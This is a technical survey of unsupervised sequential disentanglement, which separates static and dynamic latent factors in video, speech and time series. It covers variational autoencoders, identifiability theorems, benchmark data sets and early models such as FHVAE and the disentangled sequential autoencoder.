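# Separating static from dynamic factors in sequences without labels, and what this does for interpretability

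## What it means to split a sequence into a static and a dynamic part

Sequential disentanglement is the machine learning problem of building a model that describes a recording with two separate sets of numbers, one for what stays the same throughout and one for what changes. The recording may be a video, a stretch of speech or a series of sensor readings.

In a short clip of a woman breaking into a smile, her identity stays fixed while her expression changes, an example from *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025). A model that separates the two well would store her face, her hair and probably the wall behind her in a single vector s, the static code. It would store how much she is smiling and which way her head is facing in a series of vectors d_1, ..., d_T, the dynamic codes, one for each of the T frames. Given her s and the dynamic codes from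 a clip of a frowning man, the model should generate a clip of her frowning.

Speech divides similarly into a voice and the words spoken. Pitch and volume hardly vary across a recording while the phonetic content varies a great deal, according to *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026), though the speaker also affects how that content sounds. Early models of this kind date from 2017 and 2018. *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder* (Li and Mandt, 2018) proposed one static code for the whole sequence and one dynamic code for each frame, an arrangement that later work mostly follows. One recent use is speaker verification, which checks a claimed identity by voice. *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (Chazaridis, Belal and colleagues, 2026) attempts this without speaker labels or transcripts.

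A static factor is a property of the thing recorded that does not change within one sequence, and a dynamic factor is one that changes from one time step to the next. Which factors count as static therefore depends on how the recording was cut into sequences. Li and Mandt cut speech into 200-millisecond pieces, which are so short that a long vowel can fill much of one and look as constant as the speaker's voice. Similarly, the month of the year is static in four weeks of weather data but dynamic in ten years. Chazaridis and colleagues make the weaker assumption that identity varies more slowly than content.

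### The task and the missing labels

The model receives a collection of sequences x_1, ..., x_T and must learn to turn each one into a single s and T dynamic codes, from which it can rebuild the sequence. Zisling, Naiman and colleagues (2025), in *DiffSDA*, write the goal as a problem of generation. The model should give high probability to the sequences it trains on:

p(x_1..x_T) = ∫ p(x_1..x_T | s, d_1..d_T) p(s, d_1..d_T) ds dd_1..dd_T

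The integral runs over every combination of codes that could have produced the clip.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee a good split. If each d_t is large enough to hold a whole frame, the model can rebuild the clip perfectly with nothing in s. Li and Mandt therefore keep d_t small, so that the face has to go into s, the code that all frames share. *Sequential Disentanglement by Extracting Static Information From A Single Sequence Element* (Berman, Naiman and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "leakage" for static information that ends up in the dynamic codes, or dynamic information that ends up in the static code.

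"Unsupervised" here means only that the model trains without labels for who is in a clip, what the person is doing or which properties are static. It still uses the fact that the frames of a clip belong together and come in a certain order. Some methods use more. *S3VAE* (Zhu, Min and colleagues, 2020) draws training signals from the data itself or from off-the-shelf models and calls this self-supervision. If an off-the-shelf model was trained on labels, the method depends on labels indirectly. Li and Mandt also see implicit supervision in a training rule that pushes apart the static codes of two sequences, because using it requires knowing that their static content differs. The rule goes wrong whenever both sequences come from the same speaker.

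For most published methods, the evidence that an unsupervised model works still depends on labels. To check whether a swap produced a frown, researchers need a way to recognise frowns. Li and Mandt used the labels of their cartoon data only to train a classifier for the tests, and most later work does something similar. Zisling and colleagues object that such a classifier, which they call a judge, limits testing to the few data sets with labels. Barami and colleagues instead try a vision-language model, a general system that answers questions about images.

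### Variational autoencoders, in brief

Many of these models are variational autoencoders or borrow parts from them. A latent variable is a quantity in the model that is not recorded in the data, such as how much the woman is smiling, so the model has to infer it. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes two coupled networks. The encoder takes an input x and returns a distribution over latent vectors z, written q(z|x), which approximates the true posterior p(z|x). The decoder takes a vector z and returns a distribution over inputs, p(x|z). The prior, p(z), is the distribution of latent vectors before the model has seen any input. It is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate.

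Ideally one would train both networks by maximising log p(x) directly. That requires an integral over all possible codes, which has no practical solution when the decoder is a neural network. Variational autoencoders maximise a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer show in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) that with a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, this amounts to penalising the squared difference between input and output. The second term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so it penalises the encoder for departing from the prior. Bandeira and colleagues explain that without this term,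 the model could encode each input in its own narrow region, far from the others, and neighbouring codes would no longer decode to similar outputs.

If the encoder returns mean μ and variance σ² for one coordinate, the penalty is the divergence from the standard bell curve, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). For a clip where μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8. If the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every clip, the penalty is zero, but the coordinate carries no information and the decoder learns to ignore it. Researchers call this collapse, and it can happen to a whole code.

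The ELBO falls short of log p(x) by exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the true posterior. Kingma and Welling point out that maximising the ELBO therefore approximately improves the generator and also improves the encoder. For sequences, z stands for s and all the d_t together.

Mutual information is the other quantity that keeps coming back. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

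I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

where H, the entropy, is uncertainty in bits. Suppose a data set has eight equally frequent speakers. Before hearing anything, a listener is 3 bits short of knowing who is talking. If the dynamic codes always narrow the field to two equally likely speakers, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so those codes carry 2 bits about the speaker. In a clean split they would carry none, and s would carry all 3.

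A stronger requirement, zero mutual information between s and the dynamic codes, is appropriate only if the factors themselves are independent. Often they are not, because the shape of an object helps predict how it will move. *Sequential Representation Learning via Static-Dynamic Conditional Disentanglement* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2024) therefore drops the independence assumption and models how the static factors influence the dynamic ones.

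A recurrent network handles the time axis by reading a sequence one step at a time and keeping a hidden state, which it computes from the current input and the previous state. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a common variant with gates that help it retain information over many steps. In DiffSDA, the model of Zisling and colleagues, one LSTM reads the sequence from beginning to end. Its last state, computed after it has read every frame, passes through a linear layer to become s. The states from all the steps pass through a second LSTM and another linear layer to become d_1, ..., d_T. A speech sample in their experiments has 68 time steps of 80 numbers each, or 5,440 in all. With 32 numbers for s and 4 for each d_t, the codes hold 304.

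### The data sets that recur

The same few data sets appear throughout this literature. Li and Mandt assembled Sprites from the artwork of an open-source video game. The details of the other data sets, except moving MNIST, come from Zisling and colleagues.

| Data set | What it contains | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites | Cartoon characters in clips of 8 frames; 1,296 characters, 9 actions | Skin colour, top, trousers, hairstyle | Walking, casting a spell or slashing, from three angles |
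| MUG | 52 people, each showing six facial expressions | Identity | Expression |
| Moving MNIST | Handwritten digits drifting across a blank frame | Shape of the digit | Position |
| TIMIT | 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, 5.4 hours in total | Speaker | Speech content |
| LibriSpeech | About 1,000 hours of English audiobooks | Speaker | Speech content |
| VoxCeleb | 22,496 videos of talking faces from YouTube | Identity | Expression and head movement |
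| PhysioNet | Records of 12,000 adults in intensive care | Patient details, type of unit | Vital signs and laboratory results |
| Air Quality | Hourly pollution readings from 12 sites in Beijing, 2013 to 2017 | Site and month | Hour-to-hour variation |

These data sets differ in difficulty and in what they test. Sprites combines six variants of each of four attributes, so every factor is known in advance. Li and Mandt suspect that identity and motion are independent there, which would make it an easy test. VoxCeleb has changing light, backgrounds and camera quality that nobody listed beforehand. For the two sensor data sets, the full set of static factors is unclear, so researchers check whether s predicts a convenient label, such as the type of intensive care unit or the month. Barami and colleagues leave time series out of their swapping tests because it is hard to say what a weather record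 should look like after its month is swapped.

### What the split promises, and how fine it is

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says that disentangled representations "hold the promise" of being interpretable and robust and of simplifying later prediction tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) list explainability and controllability among the benefits in *Disentangled Representation Learning*. For a static and a dynamic code, the claim is that someone looking at the representation can tell what each part holds and can change one part without changing the other.

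Swapping the static code can change a static factor even if the dynamic codes also contain information about it, because the decoder may not use that information. In Li and Mandt's speech experiment, the decoder received a woman's static code with a man's dynamic codes. The pitch rose towards hers, and an informal listening test confirmed that the words were preserved. Yet a speaker-matching test on the dynamic codes alone had an error rate of only about 17 to 19 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing and about 5 percent for the static code. So the swap worked, at least by ear, but the dynamic codes still contained information about the speaker's identity.

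A successful split separates the representation into two blocks of numbers, one static and one dynamic, but does not guarantee that the individual dimensions within each block are disentangled. The field has no widely agreed definition of disentanglement, according to *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024). On one view, changing a single dimension should change only one factor, so hair colour can occupy three dimensions if none of them affects anything else. Another view rules this out by requiring that a change in one factor change only one dimension.

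Wang and colleagues distinguish dimension-wise from vector-wise methods. A dimension-wise method represents each fine-grained factor with one number, which suits simple synthetic images where size is a single quantity. A vector-wise method uses a whole vector for each coarse factor, because one number can't capture something like a person's identity. They add that whether a factor is fine-grained or coarse depends on the scene, since size in a realistic image may break down into width and height.

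The block split puts the hair colour of the woman in the clip somewhere in s, but does not show which coordinates encode it. Replacing s changes her hair, age and sex all at once. Barami and colleagues treat the finer problem as a separate task, in which each factor must have its own subset of the coordinates. For example, age and sex would each have a subset within identity, and smile intensity, head movement and speed of motion would each have one within the dynamics.

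A model can separate the static block from the dynamic block perfectly without separating the individual factors within them. Suppose we rotate such a model's static vector s so that every coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones, and the decoder undoes the rotation before it draws the frames. The model still produces the same clips, and swapping codes between clips gives the same results. With the usual Gaussian prior, which rotation doesn't change, the distribution of static codes still fits too. One version might have a coordinate for hair colour while the other has only mixtures, but the two-block task doesn't favour either.

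## Deciding whether the split can be recovered from the data

Rotating the static code leaves every clip the same, so no amount of video can show which version is right. A similar change can mix static and dynamic information. A model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one solution, up to harmless relabelling such as reordering the coordinates. A model that is not identifiable may still find the split a researcher wants, but a good fit to the data is no evidence that it has.

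### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that learning a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone is impossible in general. Suppose the data come from two or more independent factors z with a joint density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. A decoder that first inverts f will produce the same data from f(z) as the original decoder produces from z. A learned code that is disentangled with respect to z is therefore entangled with respect to f(z), and the data cannot show whether z or f(z) was the real source.

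The proof builds f in stages. First replace each factor by its percentile, which gives it a uniform distribution, and then replace each percentile by the matching value on a standard bell curve. The factors are now independent standard normal variables, and their joint distribution looks the same from every direction. Rotate them so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones, then run the first two steps backwards. If two factors a and b are standard normal from the start, only the rotation remains:

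a' = 0.8a − 0.6b

b' = 0.6a + 0.8b

Each new variable has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The pair (a', b') therefore has the same distribution as (a, b). Almost any other angle also works, so there are infinitely many such functions. The percentile step extends the argument to distributions that a rotation would change, such as a uniform one.

According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, even infinite data would not distinguish the two models, because they produce the same data distribution. Letting the factors depend on one another does not help either. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) showed in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that a model is unidentifiable whenever its prior is the same for every observation.

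Favouring one solution over the others requires an inductive bias, which is an assumption built into the model, the loss or the handling of the data. Locatello and colleagues stress that the bias has to suit the data as well as narrow down the models, since it could reliably select the wrong solution. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without labels.

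The theorem treats each observation as a whole, while sequence models have more structure. The decoder builds frame t only from the static factor s, which is the same for all frames, and the dynamic factor d_t. A mixture such as 0.8s − 0.6d_t changes from frame to frame, so it can't serve as a static code. This restriction doesn't by itself show that the split can be recovered.

### A sequence that needs no static code

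Suppose a sensor records one number per step, x_t = s + d_t. The offset s is fixed for the whole sequence, the noise d_t is new at every step, and s and all the d_t are independent standard normal variables. Each reading has variance 2, and any two readings from the same sequence have covariance 1 because they share s.

A second model makes no use of s. It sets x_t = d_t and gives the dynamic codes a prior with memory. After n steps, the next value is normal with

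mean = (d_1 + ... + d_n)/(n + 1), variance = 1 + 1/(n + 1)

For n = 0, the mean is 0 and the variance is 2, which matches the first reading of the sensor. For n = 1, the mean is x_1/2 and the variance is 3/2. The second reading then has a total variance of 2/4 + 3/2 = 2 and a covariance with the first of 2/2 = 1, and both match the sensor.

The match holds for every n. In the first model, given n readings, s is normally distributed with mean (x_1 + ... + x_n)/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). The next reading adds independent noise of variance 1 to s, which gives the formula above. For example, if the first reading is 3, both models predict a mean of 1.5 for the second. Since the two models give the same distribution for the first reading and for each later reading given the earlier ones, they give the same distribution for sequences of any length.

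In the second model the static code has collapsed, and the dynamic codes contain all the information the readings give about the offset. This is ½ log₂(n + 1) bits after n steps, or half a bit after one reading and 2 bits after fifteen. There are infinitely many models between the first and the second, one for each fraction a between 0 and 1, with x_t = √a·s + d_t and dynamic codes that have variance 2 − a and covariance 1 − a. With an ideal encoder the ELBO equals log p(x), which is the same for all of these models, so the first model does not score higher on the training objective.

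Memory can also replace a static code in practice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories*, trained networks to predict physical systems such as fluid flows with unrecorded viscosity. They observe that a window of past states plays the same role as an inferred code for the system, because both identify the system for the predictor.

One way to exclude the second sensor model is to shorten its memory. If d_t can depend only on d_{t−1}, the model gives readings two steps apart a correlation of ½ × ½ = ¼, while in the real data it is ½. Detecting this difference takes at least three readings. But if d_t contains two numbers, the model can still match the data, because one number can carry the offset forward unchanged while the other holds the noise. The size of d_t therefore has to be limited as well.

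### What sharing a code across frames can guarantee

Sharing s does help under stronger conditions. The central theorem comes from work on still images, by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They consider pairs consisting of an image x and an altered copy x̃, for example a cropped or recoloured one. Whatever survives the alteration is content, and whatever may change is style. The theorem needs three assumptions:

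- The image is a smooth, one-to-one function of content and style, with a smooth inverse.
- The factors vary continuously, and practically every combination of values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing between the two images, though not necessarily every time or on its own.

Suppose an encoder g, with as many outputs as there are content variables, minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

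The first term is zero only if the image and its copy always receive the same code. The second term rewards entropy, so it prevents the encoder from giving every image the same code. Under the three assumptions, the code contains all of the content and none of the style, up to an invertible transformation. If the code depended on a style variable, it would differ in the pairs where that variable changes, and the first term could not be zero. If the code left out part of the content, its entropy would be below its maximum. Contrastive losses, which pull matching pairs together and push others apart, approximate this objective.

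Simon and colleagues treat two frames of one video clip as the image and its altered copy, so content becomes the static factors and style the dynamic ones. Their first proposition extends von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem to codes that are distributions, and it removes the need to know the number of static variables in advance, as long as the static code is large enough. The proposition requires that any two frames of a clip, or any two separate sets of frames, give the same distribution for the static code, and that this code contain as much information about s as possible. The second condition is not enough by itself, because a code computed from the whole clip can be very informative about the face and also store the smile.

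The sensor example falls outside this theory, which assumes that a single observation determines its factors. A reading of 3 could come from an offset of 1 and noise of 2, or the reverse. The assumption is more plausible for a video frame, which contains thousands of pixels, but only if the face and expression are visible.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Video Generation with Provable Disentanglement*, try to avoid assuming that the map from factors to frames is invertible. They use at least three successive frames as separate measurements of the same hidden state. Their theorem requires that neighbouring frames carry enough information about the factors, that different factor values give different distributions of frames, and that the learned static and dynamic codes be independent. They say the second requirement is much weaker than invertibility, which is true if frames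 contain noise. But in their equations a frame is a fixed function of its factors, so any two sets of factor values that produce the same frame violate the requirement. The sensor example fails it for this reason.

The guarantee for the dynamic codes is weaker than for the static code. Suppose two independent standard normal numbers describe the expression in each frame, and a model rotates this pair by an angle that depends on the static code s. For any one person the rotated pair is still standard normal, so the dynamic codes carry no information about the person's identity. The decoder also receives s, so it can undo the rotation and reconstruct the frames perfectly. But if we give the decoder the woman's dynamic codes with the man's s, it rotates them back by the wrong angle, and her smile may come out as a frown.

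Shen and colleagues' definition of a successful split allows for this, because the true dynamic factors may depend on both learned codes. In Simon and colleagues' second proposition, minimising the mutual information between the two codes gives the dynamic codes the right distribution, provided that the static code is correct and the two codes together determine the clip. The rotated codes satisfy these conditions too, so a model can meet every condition on information and still fail a swap test.

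### Telling the individual factors apart

Other theorems are about using time to recover the individual factors. They apply mostly to the coordinates inside the dynamic code and much less to the split between static and dynamic factors. Most come from nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), the problem of recovering independent signals from an unknown nonlinear mixture.

Some rely on statistics that change over time. In time-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) introduced in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, one cuts a series into windows and trains a network to tell which window each data point came from. An ideal classifier has to learn how the probability of a point x differs between windows. For independent signals z_i, this difference is a simple sum:

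log p_τ(x) − log p_1(x) = Σ_i [λ_i(τ) − λ_i(1)] q(z_i) + constant

Here λ_i(τ) describes the distribution of signal i in window τ, for instance its variance, and q is a fixed function such as the square. The unknown mixture contributes the same amount to both log-probabilities, so it cancels. The last layer of the network therefore contains the q(z_i) up to a linear mixture, which ordinary linear ICA can undo. This requires the signals to change in sufficiently different ways from window to window. The method does not recover signals that have the same distribution in every window, such as the speaker's identity within a single recording.

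Khemakhem and colleagues generalise the idea to variational autoencoders whose prior depends on an extra observed variable u, such as a time index, earlier readings or a class label, though a class label would make the method supervised. The factors must be independent given u, and u must take enough values that change the factors' distributions in different ways. For four factors whose means and variances both change, the theorem requires nine such values. The model can then recover each factor up to order and a separate distortion of its scale. If the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, the recovered factors may still be a rotation of the true ones. Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed the result for discrete data in the published paper, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

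In simulations, the correlation between true and recovered factors was above 0.95, while three autoencoders without u failed. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the ideal conditions that the guarantee requires: an infinitely flexible generator, an encoder that can represent the true posterior, infinite data, and training that reaches the global optimum.

Sparse changes can also determine the coordinates. If most steps are tiny and a few are large, an object will often move noticeably in one direction while its other properties barely change. Suppose the model penalises the absolute size of each coordinate's change. A step of length 1 along one axis has a penalty of 1. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same step changes two coordinates by 0.71 each and has a penalty of 1.41, so the unrotated axes fit better. With Gaussian steps the penalty is the square of each change, which gives 1 before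 the rotation and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 after it, so neither set of axes fits better.

Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) turned this into a theorem in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*. A model recovers the factors, up to order and sign, if the steps are sparser than Gaussian and the model has the correct step distribution and reproduces the distribution of frame pairs. They also measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in real videos, and found them even sparser than the absolute-value penalty implies. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, but in these videos, position and apparent size often change together.

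*Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (Chang and Kim, 2026) extends the extra-variable approach to dynamic factor models, which describe many parallel time series by a few hidden ones. Its theorem recovers the hidden series up to order, scale and shift if each depends only on its own past and its own innovation, the fresh random input that drives it at each step. The innovations must also be non-Gaussian, and their distribution must vary with some outside context, such as the calendar. A context variable computed from the readings themselves would break the proof.

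The model has no separate static code, and its measured advantage is small. With five hidden series and 200 time steps, Chang and Kim report a mean correlation of 0.65 with the true factors, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On data without dynamics, the ordinary autoencoder scored higher, 0.64 to 0.57. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the theorem made little practical difference at this sample size.

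### When static factors shape the motion

Heavy and light people walk differently, so gait carries information about body shape even in a perfect description of the scene. As a simple example, let b be body shape and let gait at step t be 0.6b + 0.8e_t, where b and all the e_t are independent standard normal variables. A code that stores gait exactly contains 0.32 bits about body shape after one step and 1.23 bits after eight. A training objective that requires zero mutual information between the static and dynamic codes therefore penalizes a model that stores body shape and gait correctly.

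Simon and colleagues solve this by changing what the dynamic codes are meant to store. In their model, static factors influence dynamic ones but not the reverse, since anything that depends on a changing quantity would change too. The dynamic codes hold only the part of the motion that the static factors do not explain, which is e_t in the example. This part is independent of body shape, and the decoder combines the two to produce a gait.

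The network first estimates a static code from each frame separately. During training, it shuffles these estimates among the frames of a clip before reconstruction, so storing a pose in one frame's estimate does not help rebuild another frame. A normalising flow, which is a chain of invertible layers, then converts the frame features into dynamic codes, given the static code. Because the flow is invertible, it loses no information. The prior for the dynamic codes does not depend on the static code.

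Simon and colleagues tested their model on clips of moving squares, ellipses and hearts. They kept the static code, drew new dynamic codes from the prior and used a classifier to check whether the shape was preserved. They compared their model with SPYL and C-DSVAE, two earlier models that keep the two codes independent. When shape and motion were independent, their model and SPYL reached 99 percent and C-DSVAE reached 98 percent. In a second version of the data, large objects moved more slowly and shape affected how rotation looked, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn but a heart does not. Their model stayed at 99 percent, while C-DSVAE fell to 74 percent and SPYL to 33 percent, which is chance level for three shapes. This version also introduced rotation, so the dependence between static and dynamic factors may not explain the whole drop. The pattern was similar for videos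 of a robot arm in which the lighting determined the directions the arm could move. Their model preserved the object's shape in 90 percent of cases and C-DSVAE in 44 percent.

It also becomes less clear what a swap should produce. With codes that store gait itself, giving a light person's motion to a heavy person produces a heavy body with a light person's walk, which may never occur in the data. With Simon and colleagues' codes, the heavy person walks in a way that suits their body, so the gait differs from the one in the source clip. An animator may want either result, but testing becomes harder because a changed gait no longer proves that the swap went wrong. Simon and colleagues note that they can't compute accuracy for the dynamic factors directly in this case.

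Dependence between factors also makes it harder to interpret a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a factor from a code. von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated five content and five style variables and recovered content almost perfectly in every setting. When they used the content code to predict style, it explained 6 percent of the variation if all variables were independent and 80 percent if style depended on content. Some of that increase is legitimate, because content itself predicts style when the two are dependent. But the code also explained 37 percent when variables were correlated only within each group. Content and style were still independent of each other in that setting, so the code must have picked up some style.

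### Frames that show nothing static

A silent audio frame doesn't identify the speaker, and a video frame of a person turned away from the camera doesn't show their face. Such frames violate the assumption that a single frame determines all its factors. They also violate Shen and colleagues' weaker requirement, because two speakers produce the same distribution of silent frames.

Even when one frame is silent, the speaker can be obvious from the rest of the recording. Simon and colleagues' first proposition allows a comparison between two separate sets of frames, such as the first and second halves of a clip, instead of between single frames. This makes the assumption much more reasonable if each half contains some speech. Their network multiplies the distributions estimated from all the frames, so a silent frame can return a very broad distribution and have little influence on the result.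 The shuffling step is a weak point, however, because it can assign a silent frame's estimate to a frame with speech.

Sometimes the static information is present in the data but hardly affects the loss. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their model to predict single steps of a fluid equation. Viscosity matters mainly near shock fronts, which occupy a small part of the fluid, so errors elsewhere dominated training and the code collapsed to a nearly constant value. A version that predicted the whole evolution at once learned a code that rose or fell steadily with viscosity. In their training, the encoder receives one run of a system and the decoder predicts another run with a different starting state, so the code is useful only for what the two runs share. This requires knowing which runs come from the same system.

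### Questions to ask of a data set before training

- Does the property stay fixed in every sequence, or only in some? In the setting of Simon and colleagues, a factor that changes in only some sequences belongs to the dynamic codes. The direction a cartoon character faces never changes within one of their clips, so it counts as static, although most people would call turning round a movement.
- How much of a sequence does a person need to recognise the static factor? Playing short excerpts to a few listeners is a cheap way to find out. If one frame is not enough, the static code should come from many frames.
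- How far back does the motion really depend on its own past? A dynamic prior with a much longer memory can take over the work of the static code, as can a dynamic code with spare dimensions. Sequences of only two steps may not reveal the difference.
- Could someone guess the static factor from the motion alone, for example from a stick figure of a person walking? If so, a penalty on all mutual information between the codes is inappropriate, and it's worth deciding beforehand what a successful swap should look like.
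- Are there several recordings of the same person or system, and does anyone know which ones belong together? Pairing them gives much stronger evidence about what is static, but the grouping is a form of supervision and deserves a mention in any report of the results.
- Does the application need individual factors, such as smile and head movement, or only the two blocks? For individual factors, a histogram of step sizes for a few tracked quantities shows whether changes are sparse. If they look Gaussian, the data need some other source of variation, such as a recorded context that alters the distribution of the factors.

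## Specifying the generative model and training the autoencoder

The 2017 models predate the impossibility theorem, but each already has an inductive bias. Some restrict the input to each encoder, and others restrict the codes through an extra loss or a prior.

### Models from 2017

In *Decomposing Motion and Content for Natural Video Sequence Prediction*, Villegas, Yang and colleagues (2017) built a two-encoder network that predicts the next frame of a video. The motion encoder receives only the differences between successive frames, which are zero for a wall that stays still. The content encoder receives only the last frame, which shows the scene but not how it is moving. But the network computes a new content code at every step, and nothing in the loss keeps that code constant over a clip. The network also has no prior, so it can continue a video but can't generate one from scratch.

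In *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video*, Denton and Birodkar (2017) take a content code from one frame and a pose code from a later frame of the same clip, and a decoder reconstructs the later frame from both codes. The pose code must therefore contain whatever changed between the frames, but it can also contain what stayed the same. To prevent this, they train a discriminator to predict whether two pose codes come from the same video, and they train the pose encoder to make its predictions as uncertain as possible. This removed content from the pose code so thoroughly that, in videos of two bouncing digits, the code could not record which position belonged to which digit until Denton and Birodkar gave the digits different colours.

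*MoCoGAN* (Tulyakov, Liu and colleagues, 2017) was designed only to generate videos. It draws one content vector for the whole video, and a recurrent network turns fresh noise at each step into a series of motion codes. A generator makes each frame from the content vector and the current motion code. Two discriminators compare the generated videos with real ones, one using single frames and the other using 16 frames at a time. The basic model has no encoder, so it can't recover the codes of an existing clip, which are needed to inspect a recording or swap the faces in two recordings.

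For speech, Hsu, Zhang and Glass (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled and Interpretable Representations from Sequential Data*, put the bias into the prior. Their factorised hierarchical variational autoencoder (FHVAE) cuts an utterance into segments of 200 milliseconds, about the length of a syllable. Segment n has a dynamic code d_n and a static code s_n, with these priors:

d_n ~ N(0, σ_d²)

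s_n ~ N(m, σ_s²), where m ~ N(0, σ_m²)

The vector m is the same for the whole utterance, so the penalty for deviating from the prior pulls all the static codes of one utterance towards each other. This suits the pitch of a voice but not the sequence of vowels and consonants. During training, m is a row in a table with one entry per utterance. For a new utterance, Hsu and colleagues derive a formula that sets m to the average of the encoder's static codes, pulled slightly towards zero.

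If every m is zero, the two kinds of code have the same kind of prior and nothing separates them. Hsu and colleagues therefore add a term, with weight α, that rewards the model when s_n identifies the utterance it came from. Li and Mandt note that the assumption behind this term can fail, for instance when two utterances come from the same speaker. On TIMIT, the m values did not all go to zero even without the term. Speaker matching with m had an equal error rate of 5.06 percent with α = 0 and 2.38 percent with α = 10. This improvement is a little surprising, because every TIMIT speaker reads ten sentences and the term pushes the codes for those ten apart.

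The table and the extra term both grow with the number of utterances. *Scalable Factorized Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder Training* (Hsu and Glass, 2018) reports that the original training method does not scale to thousands of hours of speech, and proposes sampling the data hierarchically instead.

Background noise is also constant within an utterance, so it belongs in the static code. Hsu and colleagues removed the noise from a recording by replacing its static code with that of a clean one. They also trained a speech recogniser on clean recordings and tested it on a mixture of clean and degraded ones. Its word error rate was 55.5 percent with ordinary audio features, 24.4 percent with the dynamic codes and 72.5 percent with the static codes. They had trained the FHVAE on degraded recordings too, though without transcripts.

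### The disentangled sequential autoencoder

Li and Mandt wanted to get the split from the probability model alone, without a discriminator or any extra loss. Their model describes how a sequence and its codes arise together:

p(x_1..x_T, s, d_1..d_T) = p(s) ∏_t p(d_t | d_1..d_{t−1}) p(x_t | s, d_t)

To produce a clip, draw s once, draw the dynamic codes one after another, and decode each frame from s and its own d_t. The prior for s is usually the standard bell curve. The prior for the dynamic codes is a recurrent network with hidden state h_t:

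h_t = LSTM(d_{t−1}, h_{t−1})

d_t ~ N(μ(h_t), σ²(h_t))

The series starts from d_0 = 0. Two small output layers compute the mean μ and the variance σ² from the hidden state. If a cartoon character has just put its left foot forward, a trained prior should give high probability to the code for the next pose in the walk. The hidden state can hold information from every earlier step, so the prior isn't limited to a fixed number of past steps.

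For Sprites, the decoder takes s and d_t and returns an image. The log-likelihood log p(x_t | s, d_t) is minus half the squared error, plus a constant. For speech, the decoder returns a mean and a variance for each of the 200 numbers that describe 10 milliseconds of sound.

The formula makes two assumptions. The first is that the static code s is independent of the dynamic codes in the prior, which *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* (2021), the source of the C-DSVAE model, writes as p(s, d_1..d_T) = p(s) p(d_1..d_T). The second is that s affects only what a frame looks like, not how the dynamic codes evolve. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* (2020), a review of such models, describes an alternative by Miladinović and colleagues in which the static code instead controls the step from d_{t−1} to d_t. That suits physical systems with a hidden constant, such as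 a reaction rate, that can't be seen in a single frame.

Li and Mandt also tested whether drawing a random d_t at every step helps. They compared their model with two others in which a single random vector determines the whole motion and a recurrent network unrolls it without further randomness. The test videos showed a ball or a square bouncing inside an irregular polygon, where tiny errors in position grow quickly. Their model filled in missing frames more accurately, especially when only a few were missing, and preserved the shape of the ball better.

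### Two encoders and what they assume

The encoder has to approximate the true posterior, which in this model has the form

p(s | x_1..x_T) ∏_t p(d_t | s, d_1..d_{t−1}, x_t..x_T)

The second factor omits frames before t because they give no further information about d_t once s and the earlier dynamic codes are known.

Li and Mandt tried two approximations. The factorised encoder is

q(s | x_1..x_T) ∏_t q(d_t | x_t)

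It computes s from the whole clip but each d_t from a single frame. This assumes that a frame shows its own dynamic factors clearly and that knowing the character would not help to read the pose. The full encoder drops both assumptions:

q(s | x_1..x_T) ∏_t q(d_t | s, x_1..x_T)

It first draws s, then feeds s along with each frame into two LSTMs that run through the clip in opposite directions.

The factorised encoder can put static information into the dynamic codes because it estimates each d_t from a single reading. For the sensor with readings x_t = s + d_t, where s and d_t are both standard normal, the best estimate of d_t from x_t alone is x_t/2, so a reading of 3 gives 1.5. Each estimate therefore contains half of the offset s, and averaging the estimates over a long sequence gives roughly s/2. An encoder that also receives s can subtract it from each reading.

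The full encoder does not match the true posterior either. *Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* points out that this encoder leaves out the earlier dynamic codes and includes past frames, which the true posterior does not depend on.

### Deriving the training objective

Write x for the whole sequence and d for all the dynamic codes. The probability of x is an integral over every combination of codes. Multiplying and dividing by the encoder's distribution turns that integral into an average over codes drawn from the encoder:

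log p(x) = log E_q[ p(x, s, d) / q(s, d | x) ]
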